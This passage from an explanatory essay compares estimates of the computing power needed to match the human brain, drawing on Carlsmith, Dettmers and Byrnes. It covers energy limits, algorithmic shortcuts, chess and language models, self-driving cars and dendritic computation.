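His other starting point is the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, takes about 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, and at that rate the network needs 10^10 FLOP/s. In 2020 such networks still made mistakes that people would not, so Carlsmith multiplies by 10, 100 or 1,000 to estimate the compute needed to fully match human performance. He then divides by the share of the brain he assumes does comparable work.

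| Case | FLOP/s for human-level image recognition | Share of the brain's capacity | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10^11 | 0.1% to 1% | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Middle | 10^12 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| High | 10^13 | 0.003% to 0.03% | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

Carlsmith calls his values for both inputs "very made-up". The visual cortex also helps with movement, prediction and learning, so it is unclear what share of it to compare with a program that only labels photographs. The calculation is more useful for checking what a given total implies. A total well above 10^17 FLOP/s requires assuming that EfficientNet-B2 uses about a thousandth of the compute needed to match just 1% of the primary visual cortex, which handles the first stage of cortical vision. Carlsmith takes this as a weak sign that his range is not much too low.

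### The energy limit

The brain's energy supply offers a possible ceiling that does not depend on how neurons work. According to Landauer's principle, a result in physics, erasing one bit of information releases at least a certain amount of energy as heat:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, E is 2.97 × 10^-21 joules. The brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most

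20 ÷ (2.97 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

Anders Sandberg made the same calculation in 2016 and got 1.6 × 10^22, because he used a minimum energy of 1.3 × 10^-21 joules. The formula gives that value if you use a base-10 logarithm instead of the natural one, which probably explains the difference.

Converting bits into FLOP/s requires an assumption about how many bits each operation erases. Ordinary arithmetic loses information. When a computer replaces 2 and 3 with their sum, for example, it can't recover the original numbers. If each operation erased a single bit, an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith puts the limit at about 10^21 FLOP/s for 8-bit operations and about 10^19 for multiplication as today's digital circuits perform it.

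These are limits on a digital computer with the brain's energy supply. They cap the compute needed to match the brain only if the brain erases at least one bit for every FLOP that a computer would need to do the same work. The brain might not meet that condition, since a physical process in a cell could do with few erasures what a computer needs many erasures to do. In theory, any computation can run with very few erasures, with a manageable increase in steps and memory.

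Carlsmith still thinks the requirement is unlikely to exceed these limits, partly because several experts were confident that the brain uses far more than the minimum energy. He cites a 1998 estimate by Laughlin and colleagues that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum. At that efficiency, 20 watts would support roughly 10^14 to 10^17 bits a second. Byrnes gives the example of a neuron pumping ions along the whole length of its axon to carry a spike, which uses energy to move a bit without computing anything.

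Dettmers' estimate is 1.075 × 10^21 operations a second. Within the energy limit, the brain could perform that many only if it erased no more than about six bits per operation and used no energy for anything else. Real cells are so much less efficient that the brain almost certainly does not carry out anything like these operations one by one. His figure could still be right for the compute needed to imitate the brain on a digital computer, but much of that compute would then be overhead from the imitation.

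### Communication within the brain

Carlsmith's last method uses the rate at which the brain moves information as a clue to how much it computes. The reasoning is that a computer needs to move data as well as calculate, and its designers gain little from adding far more of one capacity than the other can use. Carlsmith discusses this method only briefly and did not check the estimates.

AI Impacts measured communication in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a unit from a benchmark in which a computer searches a large random network by following its links. If each spike arriving at a synapse counts as following one link, the brain performs at about 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 TEPS. Eight leading supercomputers performed 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. A brain with the same ratio of FLOP/s to TEPS would perform 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

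Paul Christiano loosely estimated that the brain's capacity to move information is comparable to that of a V100 chip, or somewhat worse. If the brain's capacity for arithmetic is comparable too, it needs 10^14 FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith adds that comparing the two on memory and energy use would complicate the argument.

Both calculations assume that the brain's ratio of communication to computation is similar to that of computers. The ratio is consistent among supercomputers, but that may reflect the programs their owners run and the price of their parts, neither of which affected the brain. Even among computers, basing the estimate on a different kind of machine changes it by at least two orders of magnitude.

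### Carlsmith's probabilities

Carlsmith thinks there is a better than even chance that a computer with suitable software could match the brain with 10^15 FLOP/s, and a less than 10% chance that it would need more than 10^21. These probabilities are his own judgments, since there is no agreed way to calculate them from the evidence. His median estimate for the kind of brain model that best fits his first method is also about 10^15 FLOP/s.

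These judgements cover a wider range than 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, which comes from the first method alone. They leave up to half of the probability above 10^15, and some chance that the requirement is more than four orders of magnitude above 10^17. Carlsmith therefore allows that Dettmers' estimate could be right, though he thinks it very unlikely.

Ten V100s, which cost about $100,000 in 2020, would reach 10^15 FLOP/s at their peak rate. Carlsmith cautions that this does not mean human-level AI is close, because creating the software could be extremely difficult even with the hardware.

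### Byrnes' case for one graphics card

Byrnes asks how much compute a human-level system would need once researchers had spent a few years making it efficient. The system must be able to invent new science and technology as well as the mathematician John von Neumann could. In January 2023 he gave a 75% chance that a single gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run such a system at human speed, and an 85% chance that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run it at at least a fifth of human speed. At the time, the median estimate from 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, for a less demanding standard of human-level AI.

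Byrnes uses Carlsmith's first method with lower inputs. He prefers 10^14 synapses to 10^15, because the higher figure is based on giving all neurons as many synapses as the large cells of the cortex. He also thinks the average firing rate is closer to 0.1 spikes a second than to 1. These values give 10^13 to 10^14 synaptic events a second, and he counts one FLOP for each. The result is at most 10^14 FLOP/s. For comparison, the RTX 4090 performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

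He considers even this very conservative, because a program designed to produce the same results as the neurons should need less compute than a simulation of them. As with the Z80, simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator is a very slow way to multiply two numbers. He would reduce the estimate for the brain by a factor of perhaps 100, though he admits he doesn't justify that number.

In December 2025 he added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console, ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer tried to copy its behaviour perfectly in software and struggled to make the copy run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC. Less faithful copies had played the same games well enough on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. But the programmers who wrote those copies knew what the console's instructions did, and nobody has comparable knowledge of the brain, so we can't tell from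 this example whether the right factor for neurons is 100, 2 or 10,000.

#### How much an adult remembers

A graphics card also has to store what the system knows and read it quickly enough. Byrnes estimates the amount of storage needed by comparing people with GPT-3. He guesses that engineers could compress GPT-3 to about 100 gigabytes and that it would still contain 100 times as much information about vocabulary, celebrities, insects and so on as any person knows. A person's knowledge of this kind would then take up about one gigabyte. He assigns it to roughly a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex would hold about ten gigabytes.

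This is only about 0.001 bits per synapse. Byrnes suggests that the brain uses so many synapses because each one calculates as well as stores information, so a fact used in 1,000 different calculations may need 1,000 synapses. A computer can store the fact once and look it up whenever it is needed. The RTX 4090 reads 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could read ten gigabytes 100 times a second. Most memories also go unused until something prompts them, so he doubts that the system would need to read everything each time.

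In June 2024 Byrnes published two corrections. A reader had reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimated the text of those books at perhaps three gigabytes, possibly much more, and raised his limit for human memory from 10 gigabytes to 100. He also conceded that he had confused the amount of useful information a brain holds with the amount it can hold. A system that is still learning may need spare capacity to keep track of many possible ideas about the world, nearly all of them wrong.

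He left his probabilities unchanged because he had already allowed for errors of this size. But 100 gigabytes would not fit in the RTX 4090's 24 gigabytes of memory, and even if it did, the card could read through it only ten times a second. If people remember that much, the argument for a single card depends on most memories being dormant, so that the PC can keep them in slower storage until they are used.

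#### Sparse activity on dense hardware

Several commenters objected to comparing the number of events in the brain with a graphics card's advertised speed. These cards reach that speed when they multiply large, dense tables of numbers, in which every entry takes part in the calculation. In the brain, most pairs of neurons aren't connected, and most synapses are inactive at any given moment. One commenter calculated that fitting 10^14 synapses into dense tables would take at least 10^15 entries, most of them zero. Updating them all 100 times a second would take 10^17 FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes' figure.

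Leaving out the zeros makes memory bandwidth the limit. The card would then have to fetch about one byte from memory for each operation, or 10^14 bytes a second. An RTX 4090 can fetch only 10^12, so the same commenter concluded that one brain-sized network would need about 100 cards.

An engineer who works on chips for running neural networks made a similar estimate. He found that a few dozen data-centre chips could handle the arithmetic for a network the size of the brain. But its weights would fill 68 terabytes even at one byte each, and holding them would take about 960 chips, costing perhaps $50 million.

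Byrnes replied that these calculations assume a program that simulates each neuron and synapse separately. Programmers could organise the work to suit the chip instead, and the engineer agreed that they would probably find a design that needed less memory.

The first commenter was also sceptical because he thought networks that use little memory generally need more computation, so compressing the brain's knowledge into a few gigabytes would raise the number of operations. Byrnes again cited GPT-3 in reply. By his estimate, the tenth of the cortex that handles language and concepts performs about 3 × 10^12 operations in the 0.3 seconds it might take to think a thought. A comparable step in GPT-3 takes about 3 × 10^11, so GPT-3 is more compact and also needs less computation. The comparison assumes that the two steps accomplish similar amounts of thinking, and Byrnes himself calls it vague.

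He lists four ways he might be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more. He thinks the most likely is that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and make up for it with scale. Problems nobody has thought of are next, followed by the possibility that his memory argument is mistaken and a system needs 10 to 100 terabytes. He thinks the least likely is that researchers will settle on a needlessly complicated design and fail to simplify it within a few years. If researchers did miss a principle or fail to simplify their design, 10^14 FLOP/s could still be enough in theory while every system anyone knew how to build needed far more.

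## The argument that the brain does not set the requirement

Carlsmith and Dettmers disagree about how much computing the brain does, but how much a machine needs may not follow from either estimate. Even a perfect estimate would describe only one way of being intelligent, which evolution reached under limits that engineers don't share. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and a baby's skull has to fit through the birth canal. Neurons are also slow. Dettmers writes that most receive signals and fire 50 to 1,000 times a second, while a computer chip goes through billions of cycles in that time.

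These differences are good reason to expect that engineers will build a system unlike a brain. Whether it would need less compute depends on how each limit affected the brain's design.

### What the limits did to the brain

An animal whose brain did the same work with fewer spikes would need less food, so limits on energy and size should have pushed the brain towards fewer operations. An engineer with a power station is free of these limits, but that mainly makes it possible to use more operations than the work requires.

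In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagines that human-level AI needs only a simple neural network ten times the size of a brain. He argues that even then, human brains would look as they do now. Evolution would still have favoured a smaller brain full of specialised parts, because one ten times bigger would use ten times the energy, make its owner less mobile and make birth harder. He concludes that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that AI will be hard to build. But the network in his example is bigger than a brain and could easily need more compute.

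In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers argues that digestion, not the birth canal, limits the size of the brain. A pregnant woman has to feed two brains, he says, and her gut could not absorb enough food if both were larger. Neither limit applies to a data centre.

The slowness of neurons could have made the brain use more operations than a faster machine would need. If a neuron needs about five milliseconds to respond, recognising an object in 200 milliseconds leaves time for only about 40 steps in a row, so the brain has to do a great deal at once. Suppose a machine must find a word in an alphabetical list of 100,000. If it has time for only one step, it must compare the word with every entry simultaneously, which takes 100,000 comparisons. If it has time for 17 steps, it can halve the list each time and needs only 17 comparisons. A fast chip can use such sequential methods wherever they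 exist, but nobody knows how much of the brain's work they could replace.

Byrnes gives a possible example in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He thinks the whole cerebellum is a workaround for how slowly neurons pass on signals. If so, a machine with fast connections wouldn't need a cerebellum, but on Dettmers' figures leaving it out would save only about half of the total compute.

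Evolution also selected brains for survival, not for writing software or doing physics. In 2018 Paul Christiano suggested that a mind no smarter than a crow, but designed for science and engineering, might outdo people at both. He offered this as a possibility nobody could yet rule out.

Byrnes doubts that savings of this kind will be large. He estimates that leaving out things an AI doesn't need, such as the sense of smell, would reduce the compute required by perhaps a factor of two. He also mostly rejects the opposite view, that evolution filled the brain with finely tuned machinery whose efficiency programmers will take a long time to match. If that view is right, early human-level systems will need more compute than the brain.

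The online essay *Brain Efficiency* argues for taking the brain as a guide. It describes brains as highly efficient and predicts that human-level AI will use compute and data in similar ways. Taking the brain as a guide doesn't require a high estimate. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, which also argues that biology uses energy very efficiently, puts the brain's total over 30 years (about a billion seconds) at 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP, which is only 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP/s.

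### Birds and aircraft

LeCun's comparison with flight, which Dettmers answered in 2015, is the usual example of engineers matching nature with a simpler design. Kokotajlo develops it further. Around 1900, a sceptic could have listed many things birds did that nobody understood, such as soaring for long distances without flapping. Aircraft turned out not to need most of these abilities, and they flew despite using far more energy than birds.

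Kokotajlo thinks the main obstacle to powered flight was the engine. Using data on the power and weight of historical engines, he found that powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle in power per kilogram. He thinks the Wright brothers flew first because of their skill, but that engine progress determined the decade in which someone would fly.

This weakens the comparison as an argument against Dettmers. It suggests that machines succeed with a cruder design once they match nature on the quantity that matters most. If that quantity is compute and the brain's figure is 10^21 FLOP/s, the history of flight gives no reason to expect success at 10^15. Kokotajlo himself calls the comparison weak evidence, and it is a single case.

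*Brains, Planes, Blimps, and Algorithms* points out that the Wright brothers spent a lot of time studying birds, developed simple models of lift from them and tested those models in wind tunnels. AI has no comparable models. An aircraft designer can calculate the power needed to keep a given weight in the air, whatever the wings are made of, but nobody has an equation for the compute needed to write a good scientific paper.

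This gap gives some force to Dettmers' complaint that the hope of better algorithms is unfalsifiable. He points out that the standard model of particle physics is incomplete but still lets engineers build things. A theory that nobody could use until every particle had been found would be worthless, he argues, and so is a promise of algorithms that don't exist yet. This is a fair point about how to direct research, but people can test the hope one task at a time by writing programs.

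### Shortcuts

Programmers often find ways to get the same result with far less arithmetic. Convolution, the operation at the centre of Dettmers' estimate, is a well-known example.

The direct method takes N × n multiplications for an input of N numbers and a filter of n numbers. The fast Fourier transform, or FFT, offers another route. It rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Convolving two lists has the same effect as multiplying their waves frequency by frequency, so a program can:

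1. transform the input;
2. multiply it by the transform of the filter, which the program can work out once and keep;
3. transform the product back.

The answer is the same, apart from rounding errors. Transforming a list of P numbers takes about 5 × P × log2(P) operations, and multiplying the waves takes about 6 × P. P must be at least N + n − 1 and is usually rounded up to the next power of two. For the average neuron in Dettmers' formula, N is 50,000, n is 1,250 and P is 65,536. The two transforms take about 10.5 million operations and the multiplication takes 0.4 million, for a total of about 10.9 million, compared with 62.5 million for the direct method.

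The saving depends heavily on the size of the problem. Treating each cell's convolution as one-dimensional gives these figures for one pass:

| Cell in Dettmers' model | Input × filter | Direct method | FFT method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granule cell | 75 × 60 | 4,500 | 22,000 |
| Average neuron | 50,000 × 1,250 | 62.5 million | 11 million |
| Purkinje cell | 500,000 × 50,000 | 25 billion | 220 million |

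The direct column counts only multiplications, as Dettmers does, while the FFT column also counts additions, so the comparison slightly favours the direct method. Using the direct method for granule cells and the FFT for the rest, as a sensible programmer would, would lower the estimate by cell type from 9.5 × 10^20 to about 8 × 10^19 FLOP/s, even if everything Dettmers assumes about neurons is correct.

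A textbook technique removes one order of magnitude from his figure, not six, and it works only because convolution has a regular structure. A commenter on *Comments on “The Singularity is Nowhere Near”* suggested further shortcuts. Some neurons might behave so much like switches that a single bit could represent each one. The activity of a large circuit might settle into a few patterns, so a program could track only those. Both ideas are plausible, but nobody can say how much computation they would save without knowing what the circuits do.

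### Why a lower bound is hard to find

Each shortcut reduces the compute that a particular design needs, and the next shortcut might reduce it again, so the compute needed to simulate a brain is at best an upper bound on what human-level AI needs. Another reader of *Comments on “The Singularity is Nowhere Near”* thought Dettmers' analysis would be much more reasonable as an estimate for whole brain emulation than for human-level AI.

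Dettmers made a stronger claim in November 2017, when he told a reader that human-level AI would take at least a century at the current rate of progress and called this a lower bound. To support that bound, he would have to show that no program could achieve human-level AI with much less compute.

Some arguments of that kind exist, but they give tiny numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, has claimed that a superintelligence could probably run a mind equivalent to a human's on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. Byrnes mentions the objection that a system seeing in real time must do at least a few operations on every pixel of every frame. Modest video, at 640 by 480 pixels and 30 frames a second, contains 9.2 million pixels per second. Three operations on each pixel would come to about 2.8 × 10^7 a second, too many for a chip that ran at around 10 million cycles a second.

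This argument applies to almost any design because it is based on the task instead of the brain. However, a program could look closely at only a small part of each picture, much as people see fine detail only at the centre of their vision. Byrnes adds that a 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory, which he suspects is too little to hold the knowledge needed to get by in the world.

The commenter who listed the shortcuts proposed another lower bound, the speed at which a person can imitate a computer. Someone with pencil and paper might do one multiplication every ten seconds, or 0.1 FLOP/s. In principle, a person could do anything that a computer of that speed could do, so matching people should take a faster computer. The commenter called this bound rather useless and noted that it might not hold, because a slow computer running some brilliant unknown program could still outperform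 people, who wouldn't know which steps to imitate.

These bounds differ from Dettmers' 10^21 FLOP/s by at least 13 orders of magnitude. Theory does little to narrow that gap, so the best evidence comes from systems that already work.

### What working systems run on

Christiano remarked that a "brain" far smaller than an insect's can play chess much better than any human, though chess once seemed to require a great deal of intelligence. Byrnes checked this against programs in the style of DeepMind's AlphaZero, which he thinks can reach superhuman chess with fewer than 50 million parameters (adjustable numbers). A honeybee, by comparison, has about a billion synapses.

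That comparison is about size, and running compute is another matter. A network of this type uses most of its parameters again at each of the board's 64 squares, so evaluating one position takes up to

2 × 50 million × 64 = 6.4 × 10^9 FLOP.

A program that examines 10,000 positions a second would need 6.4 × 10^13 FLOP/s. That may well be more arithmetic than a bee's brain does, but it is about 16 million times less than Dettmers' figure.

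Chess is a narrow task. Language models handle a much wider range, and their running compute is easy to estimate. They produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every parameter in use takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so

running compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens per second.

"Active" matters because many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token. An open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, might have 49 billion active parameters, a size found among the large open-weight models of 2026. At 100 tokens a second it needs

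2 × 49 × 10^9 × 100 ≈ 10^13 FLOP/s.

The formula leaves out the computation that relates each token to the text before it, and this computation grows as the text gets longer. It also does not account for memory, which has to hold the inactive parameters as well as the active ones.

Reaching 10^21 FLOP/s would take about 100 million copies of this model running at once. People speak at roughly three tokens a second, and the model would need only about 3 × 10^11 FLOP/s to match that. But many models write out long chains of working before they answer, and generating tokens faster than speech lets them finish in a reasonable time.

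Dettmers' own recent research shows how much models of this size can do. *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (Dettmers, 2026) describes teaching small open-weight models to fix software. He tested them on SWE-bench, where a model gets a report of a real bug and has to repair the code. In 2024, a model with 8 billion parameters solved almost none of the problems, and the best commercial models solved about 30%.

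He found that the small model often failed because it copied the names of functions slightly wrong. Adding a program that looked up the closest real name raised its score to 7%. Making sure the model properly closed its commands to other software raised the score to 14%, and further fixes of this sort raised it to 24%, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o. At 100 tokens a second, such a model needs around 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s. It still failed on three-quarters of the bugs, but the improvement came from better software around the same network, with hardly any extra arithmetic.

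By January 2026 he and his colleagues could train a 32-billion-parameter model on a company's private code until it matched or beat the larger model it learned from, at least on that code. He also reports that an AI model produced more than 95% of the text of *Why AGI Will Not Happen* from his dictation. The ideas were his, so this is evidence only about the model's ability to write.

None of these systems closely resembles a brain. The science historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine (2025) that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all". This difference makes the results more useful for the question of required compute, although people often raise it as a reason to doubt AI. The results show that quite different designs can do some of the same work.

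#### What they still do badly

Dettmers could accept all of this and reply that these tasks were never the hard ones. He argues that a system isn't general unless it can do physical work, which he calls the largest part of the economy. Factory robots are fast and precise in controlled conditions, but he notes that sewing a sleeve onto a T-shirt is still an unsolved problem.

Such work may well need more compute than chess or programming. Animals have been evolving to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent, and the brain may do it inefficiently with circuits that evolved for other purposes. If so, machines would match people first on the tasks that need the least compute. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so scaling Dettmers' estimate down by neuron count gives almost 10^18 FLOP/s for its brain. Mice move through cluttered places better than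 most robots, and no robot carries a computer nearly that fast.

But robots lack more than compute. They have poor hands, few sensors in their skin and much less recorded experience to learn from than language models have. Mice move well without a human-sized brain, but that doesn't establish how many FLOP/s it would take to match a mouse's brain.

People also learn from far fewer examples than today's networks do. Kokotajlo replies that such a weakness counts against AI only if human-level performance requires the missing ability and engineers are unlikely to find it soon. He thinks this could be argued of learning from little data, because a system that manages a company or designs chips can't make thousands of expensive mistakes first. Even then, a better learning method or more training might solve the problem without increasing the compute needed to run the system.

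There is therefore strong evidence that individual tasks can take far less than 10^21 FLOP/s. Playing chess, writing prose and fixing many software bugs take at most 10^14 FLOP/s, one ten-millionth of that amount. But nobody has yet shown that one system using so little compute can do everything people do, including manual work and learning a new job in a few weeks.

### The dispute over self-driving cars

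Driving is a better test than chess because it combines seeing, predicting, planning and moving. A long essay estimated the brain's compute at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s and called human-level AI by 2043 very unlikely. In a 2023 online debate with one of its co-authors about what driving implies, a critic pointed out that self-driving cars ran on about 10^14 FLOP/s.

The critic used the essay's own probabilities: a 60% chance that researchers would have the necessary algorithms by 2043, and a 20% chance that these would need a thousandth of 10^20 FLOP/s. Together they give only a 12% chance that 10^17 FLOP/s would be enough to do what a brain does. If driving takes a tenth of the brain's compute, a car would need 10^16 FLOP/s even in that optimistic case. The critic therefore thought his opponent should be shocked if cars could drive on 10^14 FLOP/s, however much data they had learned from.

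The essay's co-author called this an excellent argument but was reluctant to change his estimate. He listed situations that self-driving cars handled badly in 2023, such as crowded car parks, heavy snow, unfamiliar signs or a firefighter waving traffic around a fire. Handling these well might take orders of magnitude more compute. He suggested that brittle driving might use 0.1% of the brain's power and robust driving 10%, but said he didn't really know.

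The estimate depends heavily on the share of the brain that driving is assumed to use. If 10^14 FLOP/s does the work of 10% of the brain, the whole brain is equivalent to 10^15 FLOP/s. If it does the work of 0.1%, the figure is 10^17. An estimate of 10^21 would require driving to use only one ten-millionth of the brain, which is hard to believe because driving takes up so much of a driver's vision and attention. The calculation has the same weakness as Carlsmith's estimate from the visual cortex, because nobody can measure the share of the brain that corresponds to a program.

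The co-author also applied the essay's method to driving. He assumed that driving uses 1% of the brain, which gave 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP/s, then widened the range to 10^14 to 10^23 to allow for very efficient or very wasteful programs. He said that success at 10^14 would then be surprising but not stunning. Almost any result would fit a range this wide, but the range also gives little reason to think that 10^14 is too low for other tasks.

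His stronger point was that the cars may make up for low running compute with enormous amounts of training. They had driven millions of miles and simulated billions more, while a person learns to drive in a tiny fraction of that distance. A car that could drive on 10^14 FLOP/s after 100 miles of practice would be far more impressive. The heavy training doesn't raise the compute needed to run the car, but building a low-compute system for every human task might be infeasible if each one required as much practice.

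In October 2025, people were still arguing about how well self-driving cars drove. In *At least an equal level of data efficiency*, an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant compared the companies' claims with Soviet propaganda from 1988. Another agreed that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had made the problem easier by keeping its cars inside set areas. He cited the company's published crash data as evidence that the cars drove safely there, and concluded that this approach could automate much human work without general AI.

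The essay's co-author said he would change his mind if, by 2030, cars could quickly learn to drive in new places with new signs and rules. If they do so on computers of about 10^14 FLOP/s, it will be much harder to attribute their success to a carefully mapped city.

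## How much of a neuron's activity must be computed

Dettmers and Carlsmith roughly agree on how many neurons and synapses a brain has, but not on how much computation each neuron requires. Dettmers' formula implies 12.5 billion operations a second for the average neuron, while Carlsmith's range implies 100 to 1,000,000. Most of the gap therefore depends on which parts of a neuron's activity a computer has to calculate and which it can skip or summarise.

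### Byrnes' case against the product

In 2021 Byrnes wrote that he thought the formula behind the 10^21 figure couldn't be right. As he described it, each time any neuron updates, the computer performs at least one operation for every pairing of a synapse with a dendritic branch, at every combination of their recent time steps.

Byrnes's main objection is that each synapse sits on only one branch. For most pairs of a synapse and a branch in the same neuron, the synapse is on a different branch, often on a different dendrite, so there is little reason to calculate anything about the pair. Activity at a synapse can still affect distant branches, but Byrnes expects a program to handle this in stages. It would combine the inputs on each branch, then the branches of each dendrite, and pass on only a summary, such as whether the dendrite is producing a spike. The work then grows with the number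 of synapses plus the number of branches, rather than their product.

Dettmers defended the multiplication with the standard rule for convolutions, in which the computer applies the whole filter at every position. The rule is correct, but the filters in image networks are usually small because they cover only neighbouring pixels, while his filter covers every branch of the neuron.

Byrnes also sees no need for the 25 combinations of time steps. A program can store a few numbers that describe the neuron's present state and update them at each step. Suppose the charge in a branch fades by a constant fraction per step. If m is the stored charge, x is the new input and κ is the fraction that remains, the update is

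m(now) = κ × m(one step ago) + x(now).

Applying it repeatedly gives

m(now) = x(now) + κ × x(one step ago) + κ² × x(two steps ago) + …

One multiplication and one addition therefore account for the entire past. With steps of five milliseconds and a charge that fades over about 25 milliseconds, κ is about 0.82. The shortcut is exact only for this simple kind of fading, and a real branch may need several stored numbers. Byrnes thinks this multiplies the computation by a factor of around one, though he concedes that "around one" is loose enough that someone could use it to describe 25.

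Byrnes finally reduces his estimate by roughly a factor of ten because, at a typical time step, most synapses have received no spike for hundreds of milliseconds, so a program can skip them. This reduction is reasonable, since at average rates of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, between 2% and 18% of synapses would have received a spike in the previous 200 milliseconds.

Altogether he arrives at a figure about 50,000 times lower than Dettmers'. The average neuron in the formula has 10,000 synapses and 250 branches, and applying the cuts to it in this way gives the same factor:

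| Change | Operations per update | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original product | 62,500,000 | none |
| Store a state instead of combining time steps | 2,500,000 | 25 |
| Add synapses and branches | 10,250 | about 6,100 |
| Skip the nine-tenths of synapses that are silent | 1,250 | 50,000 |

The total for the brain would fall to about 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Byrnes asked readers not to quote this figure as his estimate of what a brain simulation needs. He was arguing against one number, had never simulated a neuron, and then deferred to Carlsmith's report for a better figure. He argued for his own figure of 10^14 FLOP/s two years later.

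In December 2025 he wrote in a note added to the post that he no longer endorsed many details of its first section, which discussed how much computing power brain-like programs took to run. One of its examples was a vision model that took 512 processor nodes about a day to train on roughly 1,000 short, low-resolution films. But he stood by everything he had written about the formula and was more confident in it than ever.

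In 2015, a commenter on an online forum objected to the rate of 200 a second, arguing that neurons fire less than once a second on average. The commenter also called Dettmers' post a series of assertions without evidence. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but Carlsmith found that rates recorded in living brains are usually between 0.01 and 10 a second.

If Dettmers means 200 as a firing rate, correcting it to 1 alone lowers his total to about 5 × 10^18 FLOP/s. If 200 is the number of updates per second, as Byrnes reads it, the low firing rate matters only because it leaves most synapses silent. Dividing by 200 and then by another ten for silent synapses would correct for the low firing rate twice.

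### The formula's numbers and the cerebellum

Dettmers states or implies two synapse totals for the whole brain, 10 trillion and 860 trillion, and both conflict with his description of the cerebellum. By his figures, its granule and Purkinje cells have 10.75 trillion synapses in total, slightly more than the lower total for the whole brain. That averages about 215 per cell, but he states elsewhere that the average cerebellar neuron has 25,000, which would put the cerebellum alone above the higher total.

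With his numbers for these two cell types and 10,000 synapses for each of the other 36 billion neurons, the total is 3.7 × 10^14 synapses, which is within the usual range. Assuming 10,000 synapses for every neuron therefore overstates the total by little more than a factor of two.

The mix of cells matters much more once the formula adds synapses and branches. In the original product, the enormous cost of the Purkinje cells made up for the tiny cost of the granule cells. With addition and a stored state, one update takes 27 operations for a granule cell, 110,000 for a Purkinje cell and 10,250 for the average neuron elsewhere. At 200 updates a second, the totals are:

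| Cells | Original product, FLOP/s | Synapses plus branches, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 50 billion granule cells | 4.5 × 10^16 | 2.7 × 10^14 |
| 100 million Purkinje cells | 5 × 10^20 | 2.2 × 10^15 |
| 36 billion other neurons | 4.5 × 10^20 | 7.4 × 10^16 |

The cerebellum's share drops from just over half to about 3%. Dettmers writes that the cerebellum does almost all of the brain's computing. The forum critic called this ridiculous, since the cortex is larger and has far more synapses. The critic seems right on this point, because the formula gives the cerebellum such a high figure only when it multiplies a Purkinje cell's many synapses by its many branches.

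### What dendrites add

Even if Dettmers is wrong about the product, he could be right that dendrites do a lot of computing. Carlsmith cites a 2017 study of living animals in which dendrites produced spikes five times as often as cell bodies during deep sleep, and ten times as often while the animals explored. The researchers suggested that dendritic spikes might account for most of brain tissue's energy use. If so, the spikes probably do something important, because energy is scarce.

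Single dendrites can also perform operations that once seemed to require a network. The review *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes dendritic spikes that are largest when the input barely reaches the threshold and weaken as the input grows. Such a dendrite can compute exclusive OR, which means responding to either of two inputs but not to both together. A simple artificial neuron can't do this, because it adds up its inputs and fires whenever the total is high enough.

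Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, gave Carlsmith a reason to think that dendritic computations need not require much compute. Many of them amount to summing a group of inputs and applying a non-linearity to the sum. Because dendrites branch like a tree, a neuron can't have more of these groups than it has inputs.

Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, and that each addition costs one FLOP and each non-linearity ten. A model without dendrites needs 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOP per update. Dividing the inputs among ten branches, each with its own non-linearity, raises this to

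10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOP,

where the last two terms pay for combining the branches at the cell body. Even with as many branches as inputs, the cost would be only about 11 times that of the model without dendrites.

This argument assumes that the program updates every synapse at every step. If it skips silent synapses, the branches can account for most of the computation. With 1,000 synapses that each receive one spike a second, only one spike arrives per millisecond on average. If the neuron has 100 branches that each take ten operations every millisecond, the branches need 1,000 operations per millisecond while the synapses need one. Carlsmith accepts that dendrites could raise his estimate by a factor of 100 or 1,000 in this way, unless a program can also skip quiet branches. Several of his experts thought a few branches or compartments per neuron would probably be enough.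 Various experts found Amodei's argument plausible, but the neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann was sceptical of it.

In a few small circuits, researchers know roughly what the neurons are for and can check how much detail matters. For example, locusts have a neuron that helps them avoid collisions. The electrical behaviour of its dendrites and cell body seems to compute a logarithm, a multiplication and an addition, which a computer could do directly in a few steps.

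In crabs and their relatives, about 30 neurons produce the rhythms that move the stomach muscles. Models that treat each neuron as a single compartment reproduce these rhythms well, and very different synapse strengths can produce much the same rhythm. Eve Marder, an expert on this circuit, told Carlsmith that the cells' biology also helps the animal switch smoothly between rhythms, which most models fail to reproduce.

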